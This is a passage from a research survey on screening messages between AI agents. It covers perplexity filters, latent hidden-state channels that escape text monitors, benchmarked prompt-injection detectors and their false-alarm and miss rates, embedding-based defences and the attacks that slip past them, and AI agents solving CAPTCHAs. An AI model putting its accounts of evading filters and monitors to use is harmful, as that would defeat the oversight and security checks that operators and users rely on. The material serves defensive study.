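False positives also accumulate, because agents exchange many messages in one task. Suppose a filter has a 1% chance of flagging each harmless message, independently of the others. If a task needs 20 harmless messages, there is an 18% chance that at least one will be flagged. If the filter flags 10% of harmless messages, as the thresholds in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* do for chat requests, that chance rises to 88%.

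Direct measurements of filters on compressed agent messages are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from computer logs, which are also harmless text that no person wrote. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes a system that trains a language model on logs and treats high-perplexity entries as possible signs of an intruder. Its performance dropped on one of four sets of logs. More than half of that set were harmless entries of kinds rare in the other three. Many contained random-looking strings, and the model gave them high perplexity because it had never seen such entries in training.

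An operator could try to avoid this by training the scoring model on its own agents' messages and using those messages to set the threshold. The log result suggests that this works until the agents write something new, which they will do often if they invent formats as they go.

A filter fitted to BabelTele could flag plain English for its unusually low perplexity, which might expose an attacker who inserts a normal sentence into a compressed conversation. But the attacker can avoid this by first compressing the instruction with the same public prompt.

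### Messages without words

BabelTele is still text, but in latent communication, agents pass each other internal numerical states. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises it in a series of layers. Each layer's output vector is called a hidden state. The model uses the final layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, and normally picks one of those tokens.

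That choice discards most of what the hidden state held, including the alternatives and how likely they were. Liu estimates that one token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each can hold about 131,000 bits, although much of that space is redundant.

Some systems pass hidden states, and others pass the key-value cache. For every token the model has read, the cache stores two sets of numbers at each layer, which the attention computation uses when the model processes later tokens. A receiver that gets this cache can continue as if it had read the sender's text itself.

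*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, a system of the first kind. It has two agents, one that plans and one that acts. As the planner writes its plan, the system collects the final hidden state for each token. A small trained network adapts these vectors and inserts them into the actor's input in place of the plan's words.

The actor has to learn to use the vectors. During training, the researchers also gave it vectors from unrelated tasks and rewarded it for responding differently to those than to the right ones. It treated the two alike for about the first 2,000 training steps, then quickly learned to tell them apart.

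The main test was ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores. With Qwen2.5-7B as the actor, the success rates were:

| What the actor receives | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| The plan as text | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| The plan's hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Eight compressed vectors | 66.4% | 60.5% |

Hidden states did better than text here, but the advantage depends on the comparison. A single agent trained on complete written plans reached 67.1% on familiar tasks and 64.9% on new ones, close to Interlat's results. In a mathematics test, that kind of training beat Interlat overall, 38.4% to 36.9%, and Interlat was ahead only on the hardest problems.

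The gain in speed is larger. Compressing a full message to eight vectors cut the time needed to produce it from 9.19 seconds to 0.39 seconds, nearly 24 times faster. On new tasks, however, the actor did slightly worse with the eight vectors than with no message.

A higher score doesn't prove that the receiver used the message's content. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this by giving the receiver a cache from a different question. On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could work out the answer alone, the swap usually made little or no detectable difference. The researchers then asked questions with four possible answers that depended on facts given only to the sender. The receiver answered every question correctly with the right cache, but did about as well as guessing, at roughly 25%, with a cache that lacked the facts. When it received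 another question's cache, 64% of its answers matched the facts in that cache. The channel therefore carries content when the receiver needs it, including misleading content.

Some researchers train the message format itself. *Transmission With Machine Language Tokens* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for agents that communicate by radio. One agent has a camera, and another has to answer a question about what the camera sees. The first sends five vectors as continuous signals, after a small network compresses each from 4,096 numbers to 256. The researchers trained the sender and the compression network on how well the second agent answered, using simulated radio noise. They didn't require the vectors to correspond to words, so even the designers have no dictionary for them.

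A perplexity filter can't score latent messages because they contain no tokens. A classifier trained on text can't score them either, and a person who opens the log sees columns of numbers. Du and colleagues acknowledge that this makes debugging and monitoring harder, and that latent messages could in theory get around safety measures that rely on language.

With Interlat's full-length messages, an operator could save the written plan, because the planner has to write it to produce the hidden states. The compressed version leaves no written plan to save, because the sender goes from one vector to the next without choosing any words.

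Defenses inside the receiving model can weaken too. In *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026), Baser, Jain and colleagues found that a model trained to ignore planted instructions followed 0.4% of them when it read the text itself, but up to 44.2% when it worked from another model's cache.

For now, latent communication suits agents that one operator runs on its own machines. The operator needs access to the models' internal states, which providers of closed models generally don't offer. The sender and receiver also need compatible models or a trained converter between them. Liu recommends natural language for messages that cross between organizations or that people need to oversee. Messages between strangers' agents, where a filter matters most, are therefore likely to remain text for longer.

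### Keeping messages readable

Agents may give up less by writing readable messages than the BabelTele figures suggest. When Zhu and colleagues compressed the records of long conversations to serve as an agent's memory, they tried both BabelTele and ordinary summaries, which anyone can read. With the full records, the agent used about 2,820 tokens per question and answered 64.8% correctly. With BabelTele it used 1,382 tokens and answered 62.5% correctly, and with summaries it used 1,366 tokens and answered 61.1% correctly. When long documents were compressed more heavily, summaries lost accuracy faster than BabelTele did.

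PACT's records are another readable option, and on OpenHands they improved the results while reducing token use. However, they leave out the agent's reasoning from the shared history, and an investigator might want it later. An operator can keep the raw output in a separate log, which uses storage instead of tokens.

Agents can also keep compressing their messages if something can decode them. BabelTele suits this approach because its prompt requires text that any language model can understand, so an operator could have a model translate messages back into prose for inspection. Translating every message would take more work than sending prose in the first place. A 1,000-token message might shrink to 280 tokens, but the translator would have to read those 280 and write about 1,000 again. The approach saves work if several agents reread the short version, or if the operator translates only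 a sample.

The translator also has to be accurate. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that an operator might choose for cheap monitoring, answered 79% of questions correctly when it read the original texts and 64% when it read Gemini's compressed versions. A monitor with that accuracy could miss the detail that made a message harmful.

One proposal for latent communication is to send text alongside the numbers. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) describes this hybrid as a way to keep more control than a purely latent exchange allows. Liu also favors a mixture, with language for final answers and justifications and latent messages for the steps between. Sending more text gives up more of the efficiency gained from latent messages. The receiver also acts on the numbers, so the text may be incomplete, and a filter that checks only the text will miss whatever the numbers add.

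Other researchers protect the numbers directly. *LCGuard* (2026) limits how much private information someone could recover from a shared cache, and *KVMARK* (2026) adds a fragile watermark, a hidden pattern meant to break if anyone alters the cache on the way. An intact watermark is evidence that the cache arrived unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the message was harmful when it was sent.

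## Trained detectors of malicious text on machine-made input

A trained detector learns from examples which texts are attacks and which are harmless, whereas a perplexity filter applies one fixed measure to every text. Operators often place a trained detector between an agent and its tools to look for prompt injections in each tool output, the data that a program returns when the agent calls it. This is easy to add because neither the agent nor its model has to change. But many detectors learned mostly from prompts, emails and other prose, while tool outputs tend to be records, lists and short confirmations.

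### How a detector learns from labeled examples

ProtectAI v2, an open detector from the security company Protect AI, is typical. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a version of DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, that sorts text into two classes: 0 for benign and 1 for injection. Training a detector of this kind usually works as follows:

1. The model reads an example and turns it into a vector, *h*.
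2. A final layer computes a score between 0 and 1, *s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))), where *w* and *b* are adjustable weights.
3. The training program compares the score with the label. The penalty is −log *s* for an attack and −log(1 − *s*) for a harmless text. A score of 0.9 therefore costs about 0.1 if the text is an attack and 2.3 if it is harmless.
4. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over thousands of examples.

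In use, the detector flags any text whose score passes a threshold, usually 0.5.

A detector can lower its training loss by using any feature that separates malicious from harmless examples, even one unrelated to attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that several detectors had learned to treat words such as "ignore" as sufficient evidence of injection, so they flagged harmless sentences containing them.

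A detector can learn to use the form of a text as a shortcut in the same way. If the harmless training examples are mostly conversational prose, and the attacks contain more brackets, labels and terse commands, the detector can learn to treat those features as signs of an attack. If the training data includes no harmless tool outputs, training never penalizes the detector for giving them high attack scores.

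*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much detectors gain from recognizing where an example came from. The benchmark combined 18 public datasets, many of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could often classify an example correctly just by recognizing its dataset. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models and reported AUC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless text. AUC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset from training and tested on it. A separate classifier could name the dataset an example came from 96.6% of the time.

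*Parallax* (2026) reports a test on 50 legitimate agent actions from ordinary software development, such as writing a file or sending an email. With every check switched on, a DeBERTa classifier flagged 14 of them as injections, each with a confidence of 1.00. The paper attributes these errors to the classifier having been trained on the text of injections, not on the contents of agents' actions.

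### Fifteen detectors on harmless tool outputs

In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026), Liu tested fifteen openly available detectors on tool outputs, the kind of text they would screen for an agent. The outputs came from two simulated environments. AgentDojo has tasks in an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging program Slack, and τ-bench has customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or an attack, so all the recorded outputs were harmless. There were 339 from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 τ-bench tasks.

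To create the attacks, Liu planted instructions in the data, ran the same calls again, and counted any output that differed from the clean run as injected. An earlier method, which searched the outputs for the planted text, mislabeled many attacks as harmless because AgentDojo formats its outputs in YAML, a notation for structured data, and breaks long text across lines. These errors would have inflated the detectors' measured false positive rates.

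The table gives results for ten of the fifteen detectors. The first four columns of figures use each detector's default threshold, and a task counts as stopped if the detector flags any output from that task. The last two columns use a threshold at which the detector flags 1% of harmless outputs in the same test.

| Detector | AgentDojo: harmless outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks stopped | τ-bench: harmless outputs flagged | τ-bench: tasks stopped | AgentDojo: attacks caught | τ-bench: attacks caught |
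|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 99.6% | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2% | 10.3% | 1.8% | 3.4% | 27.8% | 24.5% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% |
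| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

The machine-made outputs that ProtectAI v2 flagged contained no instructions. An operator who tested it only on ordinary text would have no warning of these false alarms, because it flagged just 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. PIGuard, whose developers set out to reduce false alarms from trigger words, gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a banking tool's confirmation that a password had been updated.

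Liu also changed the format or source label of some outputs while keeping their content, which eliminated many false positives. In a mixed set of harmless and injected AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard flagged 20% of the harmless ones. When Liu removed the YAML field names, it flagged only 6.7% of them and caught about as many attacks as before. Sheltron accepts a label for where a text came from. Labeling the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other" reduced its false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%.

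### Quiet detectors can still miss attacks

A detector with a low false positive rate can still miss most attacks, so the false positive rate should be read alongside the detection rate. Qualifire Sentinel flagged none of the harmless τ-bench outputs, but it caught only 22% of the attacks there at the 1% setting. An older Protect AI model flagged 3.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs and caught only 0.7% of the attacks.

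Raising a noisy detector's threshold to reduce false alarms can make it miss nearly all attacks. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73% of the AgentDojo attacks. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2% of the attacks. The password confirmation helps explain the drop. If harmless outputs score near 1.00, a threshold high enough to let them through also lets through nearly all the attacks.

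A detector's false positive rate on AgentDojo predicted its rate on τ-bench fairly well, and vice versa, but the share of attacks it caught on one benchmark was a poor predictor of the share it caught on the other. Prismor and Sheltron roughly swapped positions on attack detection. AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, with phrases like those in older collections of prompt injections. The τ-bench attacks are embedded in product names and came from a different research group.

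Liu also tested two general-purpose models as judges. Each was given the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At the 1% setting, the judges caught 55% to 57% of the AgentDojo attacks and 54% to 78% of the τ-bench attacks. Those rates are respectable for models with no special training, but the best detectors caught more, and a judge with seven or eight billion parameters takes far more computation per output.

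All these detection rates are probably higher than the detectors would achieve in real use. Liu chose each 1% threshold using the test's own harmless outputs, which an operator can't do in advance, and the attacks were fixed texts that nobody had adapted to evade the detector.

### A small error rate over a long task

False alarms accumulate over a task here as they do with perplexity filters, and one can be enough to stop it. If a detector flags a share *p* of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* messages is

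1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a detector wrongly flags 3% of harmless messages, about 46% of harmless 20-message tasks will trigger at least one false alarm. For 50-message tasks, the figure is 78%. To keep false alarms to 5% of 20-message tasks, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless message in 390.

The formula comes close to Liu's result for TestSavant-L on AgentDojo, predicting that 11% of tasks would stop when 10.3% did. Tasks there averaged 3.5 outputs, and the detector flagged 3.2% of outputs. The formula is less accurate for ProtectAI v2 on τ-bench, where it predicts 92% and the actual figure was 80%. Outputs from the same tool look alike, so false alarms probably cluster in certain tasks. Tasks also vary in length. The 46% figure is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a forecast. An agent that can retry, or manage without one output, would also lose fewer tasks than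 Liu's count implies.

Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but the sample is too small to rule out false alarms in long tasks. By the rule of three, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.9% at 95% confidence. At that rate, 16% of 20-message tasks would contain a false alarm.

### Harmless look-alikes, new subjects and encoded text

Some harmless messages resemble attacks in content as well as form. For example, a security team's agent may need to read a report about prompt injection, which will contain words used in attacks. The benchmark *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, September 2026) tested detectors on 1,472 such messages. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections of prompts, filtering by topic, and wrote the other 600 to be difficult.

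Their best detector, a version of DeBERTa they trained themselves, scored an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data, but it wrongly flagged 31% of the public look-alikes and 48% of the ones written for the test. Moving the threshold couldn't fix this, because about a third of all look-alikes scored above 0.9, well within the range of attack scores. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or better, the lowest false positive rate on the public look-alikes was still 23%.

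A simpler detector in the same study weighs individual words and word pairs. Among its security-related terms, the ones that counted most toward an injection verdict included "tool", "internal" and "system", which agents use all the time in their messages. The larger models' errors are consistent with relying on the same words, but Shire and Kim haven't shown that they do.

When the subject matter changed, DistilBERT, another small language model that the researchers trained as a detector, failed in two ways. It caught nearly all attacks in medical, legal and financial text but only 44% of those in text about code. It also flagged about 25% of harmless legal text, although that share varied widely between training runs. Averaging the results over all four subjects would hide both the missed attacks in text about code and the false alarms in legal text.

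The researchers also changed the format of harmless prompts drawn from the look-alikes, 38% of which the DeBERTa detector flagged in plain form. It flagged 72% of the prompts when they were wrapped in JSON to imitate tool output, and 92% when a line resembling a system prompt was put in front. JSON seems to have roughly doubled an already high rate. These figures come from a stress test and would be much too high as an estimate for everyday traffic.

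Even in everyday traffic, most alarms would be false because attacks are rare. If one message in a thousand is an injection, only 7% of the messages the DeBERTa detector flags at its usual low false positive rate would be injections.

An operator who tells the detector to tolerate strange-looking text may also let attacks through, because attackers can use such text too. Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues tested 14 language models on 40 harmful prompts that weren't in ordinary language in *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*. In these tests, run between April and June 2025, the average success rates were 46% for encoded text, 45% for words drawn with characters, 52% for requests split into pieces and 38% for machine-generated suffixes.

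Those rates overstate the danger because the researchers counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the model had failed to decode the prompt and replied with something irrelevant. The models are also old now, and the test had no detector in front of them. The test still shows that a model can follow an instruction in a message no person would write. Nguyen and colleagues propose decoding such text before passing it to an ordinary detector, but they haven't built or tested this.

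Detectors can learn to recognize particular disguises. In PIDS-Bench, the DeBERTa detector caught about 99% of attacks disguised with substituted or invisible characters. Its training data contained the same kinds of disguise, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect new ones.

### Comparing agents with each other

When several agents work together, a defense can look for the one that doesn't fit in. Such defenses use embeddings, vectors that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The basic method has four steps:

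1. Compute an embedding for each agent's message.
2. Combine it with the embeddings of the agents it communicates with, usually through a neural network that works on graphs.
3. Score how unusual the result is.
4. Block or ignore the agents that stand out.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes XG-Guard, which summarizes the theme of the whole conversation as a vector, then scores each agent by its distance from that theme, using both whole messages and individual tokens. It wouldn't automatically flag a conversation in compressed text, because its standard comes from the agents' own messages rather than from human writing. However, it still treats an agent's resemblance to the group as a sign of good faith.

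The ICML paper *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) explains why trained detectors can be easy to exploit. In earlier tests, attackers argued forcefully for a wrong answer while honest agents exchanged short, factual statements. A detector can separate these two groups perfectly without learning exactly which messages are harmless, so it may also accept a wide range of messages that merely resemble the honest ones.

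Suppose a detector accepts every message that scores zero or more, every harmless message scores at least γ, and moving an embedding by a distance *d* changes the score by at most *L*·*d*. A message at distance *d* from a harmless one then scores at least γ − *L*·*d*, so it passes whenever *d* is no more than γ/*L*. If γ is 3 and *L* is 10, for example, any message within 0.3 of a harmless one passes, even if it is malicious.

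Zhang and colleagues tested three attack strategies: shifting position slowly over several rounds, placing a short harmful instruction in an otherwise agreeable message, and provoking honest agents into disagreeing so that no single message stands out. With the second strategy, the attacker's messages were an average distance of 0.156 from those of honest agents, slightly less than the 0.162 between honest agents who disagreed about the answer. A detector that removes outliers could therefore remove an honest dissenter before the attacker.

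These attacks reduced the accuracy of groups of Llama agents answering general-knowledge questions from 65% to 39%. Accuracy stayed at 39% with G-Safeguard, an embedding-based defense, and fell to 33% with GUARDIAN, another defense of that type. The defenses did better in other tests. For example, when Qwen agents solved mathematics problems under attack, G-Safeguard raised accuracy from 81% to 89%, close to its level without an attack.

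One proposed defense also uses the sender's confidence, measured by how uncertain the sender's model was about the tokens it chose. Blocking low-confidence messages raised the Llama groups' accuracy on the general-knowledge questions to 53%. The signal fades as honest agents repeat what the attacker told them, so it works best in the first round. Attacks also spread faster in dense networks. They succeeded 48% of the time when every agent could read every other agent's messages, and 16% of the time in the sparsest network.

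A detector can compute embeddings from the message alone, but confidence requires the probabilities inside the sender's model. That makes confidence hard to use between agents from different companies, because the sender could withhold the probabilities or report false ones.

Embedding methods and other graph-based guards may at least block harmless work less often than a language model acting as judge. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) counted how many harmless debates between agents each guard blocked across six sets of tasks. The judge blocked 17% to 54%, including about half of the debates about code, while the paper's own graph-based guard blocked no more than 5%. Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier, blocked none, but a guard that doesn't look for manipulation between agents would also block none.

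### What retraining on agent data repairs

The strongest evidence for retraining comes from Horizon-Labs, a detector whose developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. It scored highest on both agent benchmarks and raised almost no false alarms. As far as Liu could tell, it hadn't simply memorized the test. Liu searched the five relevant sources of its training data for attack texts from the benchmarks and found none, though the search would have missed paraphrases.

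But its advantage shrank on BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and answers about code. At the 1% setting, Horizon-Labs caught 38% of those attacks, and Wolf Defender, the other leader on agent outputs, caught 3.5%. PIGuard caught 95%, and its training data included 1,116 full examples from BIPIA, though not the attacks used in the test.

PIGuard's results suggest that the form of the text around an attack affects detection more than the attack's wording. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside product records, PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs with those instructions and 56% of the outputs with the other nine. Nine instructions are too few for the small difference to mean much, but there is no sign that training on an instruction helped PIGuard detect it there.

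Training a detector on more varied data can help it work on more kinds of text. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) trained a model to recognize and refuse harmful instructions in outside data. When trained only on email, the model refused 92% of harmful instructions in email but 81% in API documentation. When trained on every kind of text in the test, it refused 91% overall.

Adding harmless examples to a detector's training data can reduce false alarms only on text similar to those examples. Shire and Kim retrained their DeBERTa detector with 419 harmless look-alikes written in the same style as their difficult test examples. False alarms on those test examples fell from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on look-alikes from public collections barely changed, from 31.4% to 31.0%. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. Shire and Kim didn't try adding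 examples from the public collections, which might have worked better. Fomin tried several standard techniques for making a classifier less dependent on its training datasets, but none closed the performance gap on unseen datasets.

Training on agent data is neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing false alarms. Sheltron's developers trained it on agent inputs, but it still flagged 11% of harmless AgentDojo outputs. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none, although its documentation mentions no such training. Meta's *prompt guard* page describes the detector's training data as a large corpus of known vulnerabilities. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, attributes a reduction in false alarms on unfamiliar data to a change in the training objective, and describes the detector as looking for explicit, known attack patterns. That narrow aim may also be why, at the 1% setting, the detector's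 two versions missed 31% to 42% of the attacks in Liu's main AgentDojo and τ-bench tests, and 68% to 90% of those in BIPIA.

Retraining therefore fixes the fault in the formats it covers, but the fault still appears in others. That may be enough for an operator whose tools return the same few kinds of record every day. It is a poor long-term answer for agents that connect to new tools or invent formats with each other, because each new format can bring back both kinds of error. Detectors can also miss attacks with unfamiliar aims. When BIPIA's hidden instructions asked for an unrelated but harmless task, no detector or judge except PIGuard caught more than 39% of them.

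Some operators may do better by using the classifier selectively. In its default setup, *Parallax* skips the classifier for the kinds of action the classifier tends to misjudge and sends them to a second evaluator that considers the context. This setup blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions, compared with 18 when every check was on. Liu recommends combining detectors with defenses that limit what a message can cause. Operators can also repeat Liu's replay on their own tools, without running a language model, whenever a tool's output format changes.

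## Tasks that only people could do: CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA gives the sender a task and judges the answer, whereas a text detector judges a message the sender has already written. CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart" (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining CAPTCHA*).

*CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003), by Luis von Ahn and three colleagues, introduced the CAPTCHA, a test that most people can pass but current computer programs can't. Its security depends on an unsolved problem in AI, such as reading badly distorted letters. If someone solves that problem, for whatever reason, the test stops working.

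### From distorted letters to small games

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) describes the arms race that followed. The earliest puzzles showed distorted letters that the text-recognition software of the time could not read. Neural networks then learned to read the letters better than people do. Websites switched to asking visitors to pick out certain objects in photographs, until image models could do that too. Companies such as Arkose Labs responded with small games, such as rotating an object or matching icons.

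*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) tested agents on 20 types of interactive puzzle. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles. The best of nine models, OpenAI's o3, solved 40%, and the others solved between 5% and 25%. Spending more didn't reliably help, since OpenAI's o1 cost the most to run and had the lowest score.

Those scores are now out of date. In February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues, several of whom had built the earlier benchmark, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of one type, which asks the visitor to select an animal. Leading models scored 80% to 90% on another type, called Bingo, in which the visitor swaps two squares of a grid to complete a row.

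The same researchers then designed 27 new types of CAPTCHA, with tasks such as counting holes, following a moving object or judging the direction of a shadow. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason for longer raised its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%.

The scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the puzzles. They kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of the trial examples and people solved more than 90%. So in early 2026 researchers could still find puzzles that people could solve and agents couldn't. This doesn't show how long such puzzles will last, and the older types had lasted less than a year.

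### Checking how the agent reached its answer

A pass rate measures only whether the final answer was right. In *HLL* (Humanity's Last Line of Verification), Song, Su and colleagues (2026) also checked whether the agent's actions supported its answer. They tested eight models in a simulator on ten families of puzzle, including typing out a short code, clicking icons in order, dragging a slider or a jigsaw piece into place, restoring a scrambled picture and lining up five pieces on a board.

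The researchers varied the conditions in three ways. They placed the puzzle in a realistic web page, sometimes with decoy buttons. For five families they made the puzzle itself harder, for example by requiring more precise alignment. For eight families they recorded what the agent did and accepted a correct answer only if the record, or trace, passed certain checks. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

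| Model | Plain puzzles, ten families | Cluttered page, ten families | Hard variants, five families | Plain puzzles, eight families | Traces checked, same eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 88.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 71.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 29.6 | 5.0 |
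| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

Harder puzzles lowered even the strongest model's score by more than the table suggests. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 98% on the plain versions of the five families with hard variants, so its score fell by about 36 points, not 28.

The trace checks differ by puzzle. For dragging puzzles, the trace must show a continuous movement over a real distance. When the agent has to click several targets, its clicks must not all land at nearly the same point relative to each target's center, because a person's clicks would vary more. On board puzzles, every move must be legal. The checks also reject an agent that keeps repeating the same wrong choice.

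These checks changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 45%. Assuming the models found the right answer as often as they had on plain puzzles, only about 27% of Claude's correct answers came with an acceptable trace, compared with 63% of Gemini's. Claude's score fell from 96.5% to zero on scrambled pictures, but only from 63% to 60% on the board puzzle.

The researchers simulated the trace checks themselves, and commercial services may use different rules. Song and colleagues report scores only for models, so the number of people who would fail the checks is unknown. The scores are also noisy. GPT-5.4 solved 36.5% of the scrambled pictures without trace checks and 50% with them. Adding a check can't make the same attempts succeed more often, so the two scores must come from different attempts, and gaps of that size are weak evidence of a real difference.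 Some of the drop may also come from the software the agents used to move the pointer, not from the models.

An agent that solves the puzzle has the ability that von Ahn's test measures, but it can still fail a trace check if it clicks more regularly than a person would. Roundtable, a company that sells this kind of detection, argues that AI systems now match people's answers on many tasks but reach them by measurably different processes. Behavioral detectors look for such differences without setting a puzzle.

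### Scores since June

Later benchmarks cover only some of the models released since Song and colleagues ran their tests. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. Two people averaged 94.1%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69.2%, Claude Sonnet 4 (a 2025 model) 55.6%, and GPT-5.4 49.4%.

The highest score, 71.7%, came from a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on such puzzles. It has nine billion parameters and anyone can download it. Before training, it scored 11.4%, largely because it rarely pressed the submit button. With five attempts at each puzzle, an earlier version of the trained model solved 86% of them at least once. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (2026) reports a similar result for puzzles modeled on those of 2,095 real websites, where a trained model with eight billion parameters beat Gemini 2.5 Pro.

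The remaining gap between people and agents is mostly in a few types of puzzle. In one, the visitor adds up the dots on several dice. People got 83% of these right and the best model got 22.5%. In another, the visitor marks every square of a grid that contains part of an object. People scored 73.5% and the best model 12.5%. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found in October that agents still had the most trouble with exact counting, continuous geometry and actions in a fixed order.

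Scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. In February, Liu, Luo and colleagues found Bingo nearly solved, but on CaptchaArena's version, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 93.5% and GPT-5.4 only 20%. Liu, Luo and colleagues gave their agents a list of the page's elements along with the screenshot, while the agents in CaptchaArena had only the screenshot and had to choose the exact pixel to click.

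### Whether a pass shows that a person is there

Defenders of CAPTCHAs claim that passing one shows a human is present, that the puzzles raise an attacker's costs, and that they slow an attacker down. Poor scores by agents on these puzzles support all three claims, but to different degrees.

If people pass a CAPTCHA with probability *h* and agents pass with probability *a*, a pass multiplies the odds that the visitor is a person by *h*/*a*. The CaptchaArena figures for people and the small trained model give a ratio of 94.1/71.7, or about 1.3. If a site thought a visitor equally likely to be a person or such an agent, a pass would raise the probability of a person from 50% to 57%. With the new puzzles that Liu, Luo and colleagues designed, the ratio against GPT-5.2 is nearly 17, so a pass would raise that probability from 50% to 94%.

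The second figure holds only if the agent gets one attempt. An agent that passes 5.9% of the time and can try 50 fresh puzzles has a 95% chance of passing at least once, if the attempts are independent. The site therefore has to limit attempts, which is hard when an attacker can return from a different network address each time.

Attackers can also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. DYNO Mapper's *CAPTCHA Solving Services and Available CAPTCHA Types* describes an industry of solving services that uses human workers as well as software. A program sends the puzzle to the service and submits the worker's answer. In that case *a* is about as high as *h*, and the site can't tell from a pass who sent the request. Even when a visitor solves the puzzle in good faith, a program may send the rest of the session's requests.

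So passing a CAPTCHA doesn't prove that a human is present. A pass can still be some evidence of a human while agents mostly fail that CAPTCHA and solving services don't cover it.

### What a puzzle costs an attacker

The more modest claim, about cost, is that a person should be able to solve one puzzle easily, but solving thousands should be expensive. Rijo considers this the original claim and calls the CAPTCHA's premise "economic rather than cryptographic". If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each pass costs *c*/*p* on average. An attack is worthwhile only if each pass earns more than that.

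CAPTCHA-solving services typically charge about $1 to $3 per thousand solutions, or 0.1 to 0.3 cents each. At $2 per thousand, an attacker who wants a million spam accounts pays $2,000. That price may stop spam that earns a tiny fraction of a cent per message, but it won't stop someone who expects to take $50 from each account.

Agents can be far more expensive. GPT-5.2's run on the new puzzles cost $3,122, which is $6 per attempt and more than $100 per pass even if it attempted all 519 puzzles in the main test set. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.2% for a total of $6.50, or about 40 cents per pass. This result, from Liu, Luo and colleagues' own table, contradicts their conclusion that attacks would be "financially ruinous regardless of the compute budget allocated".

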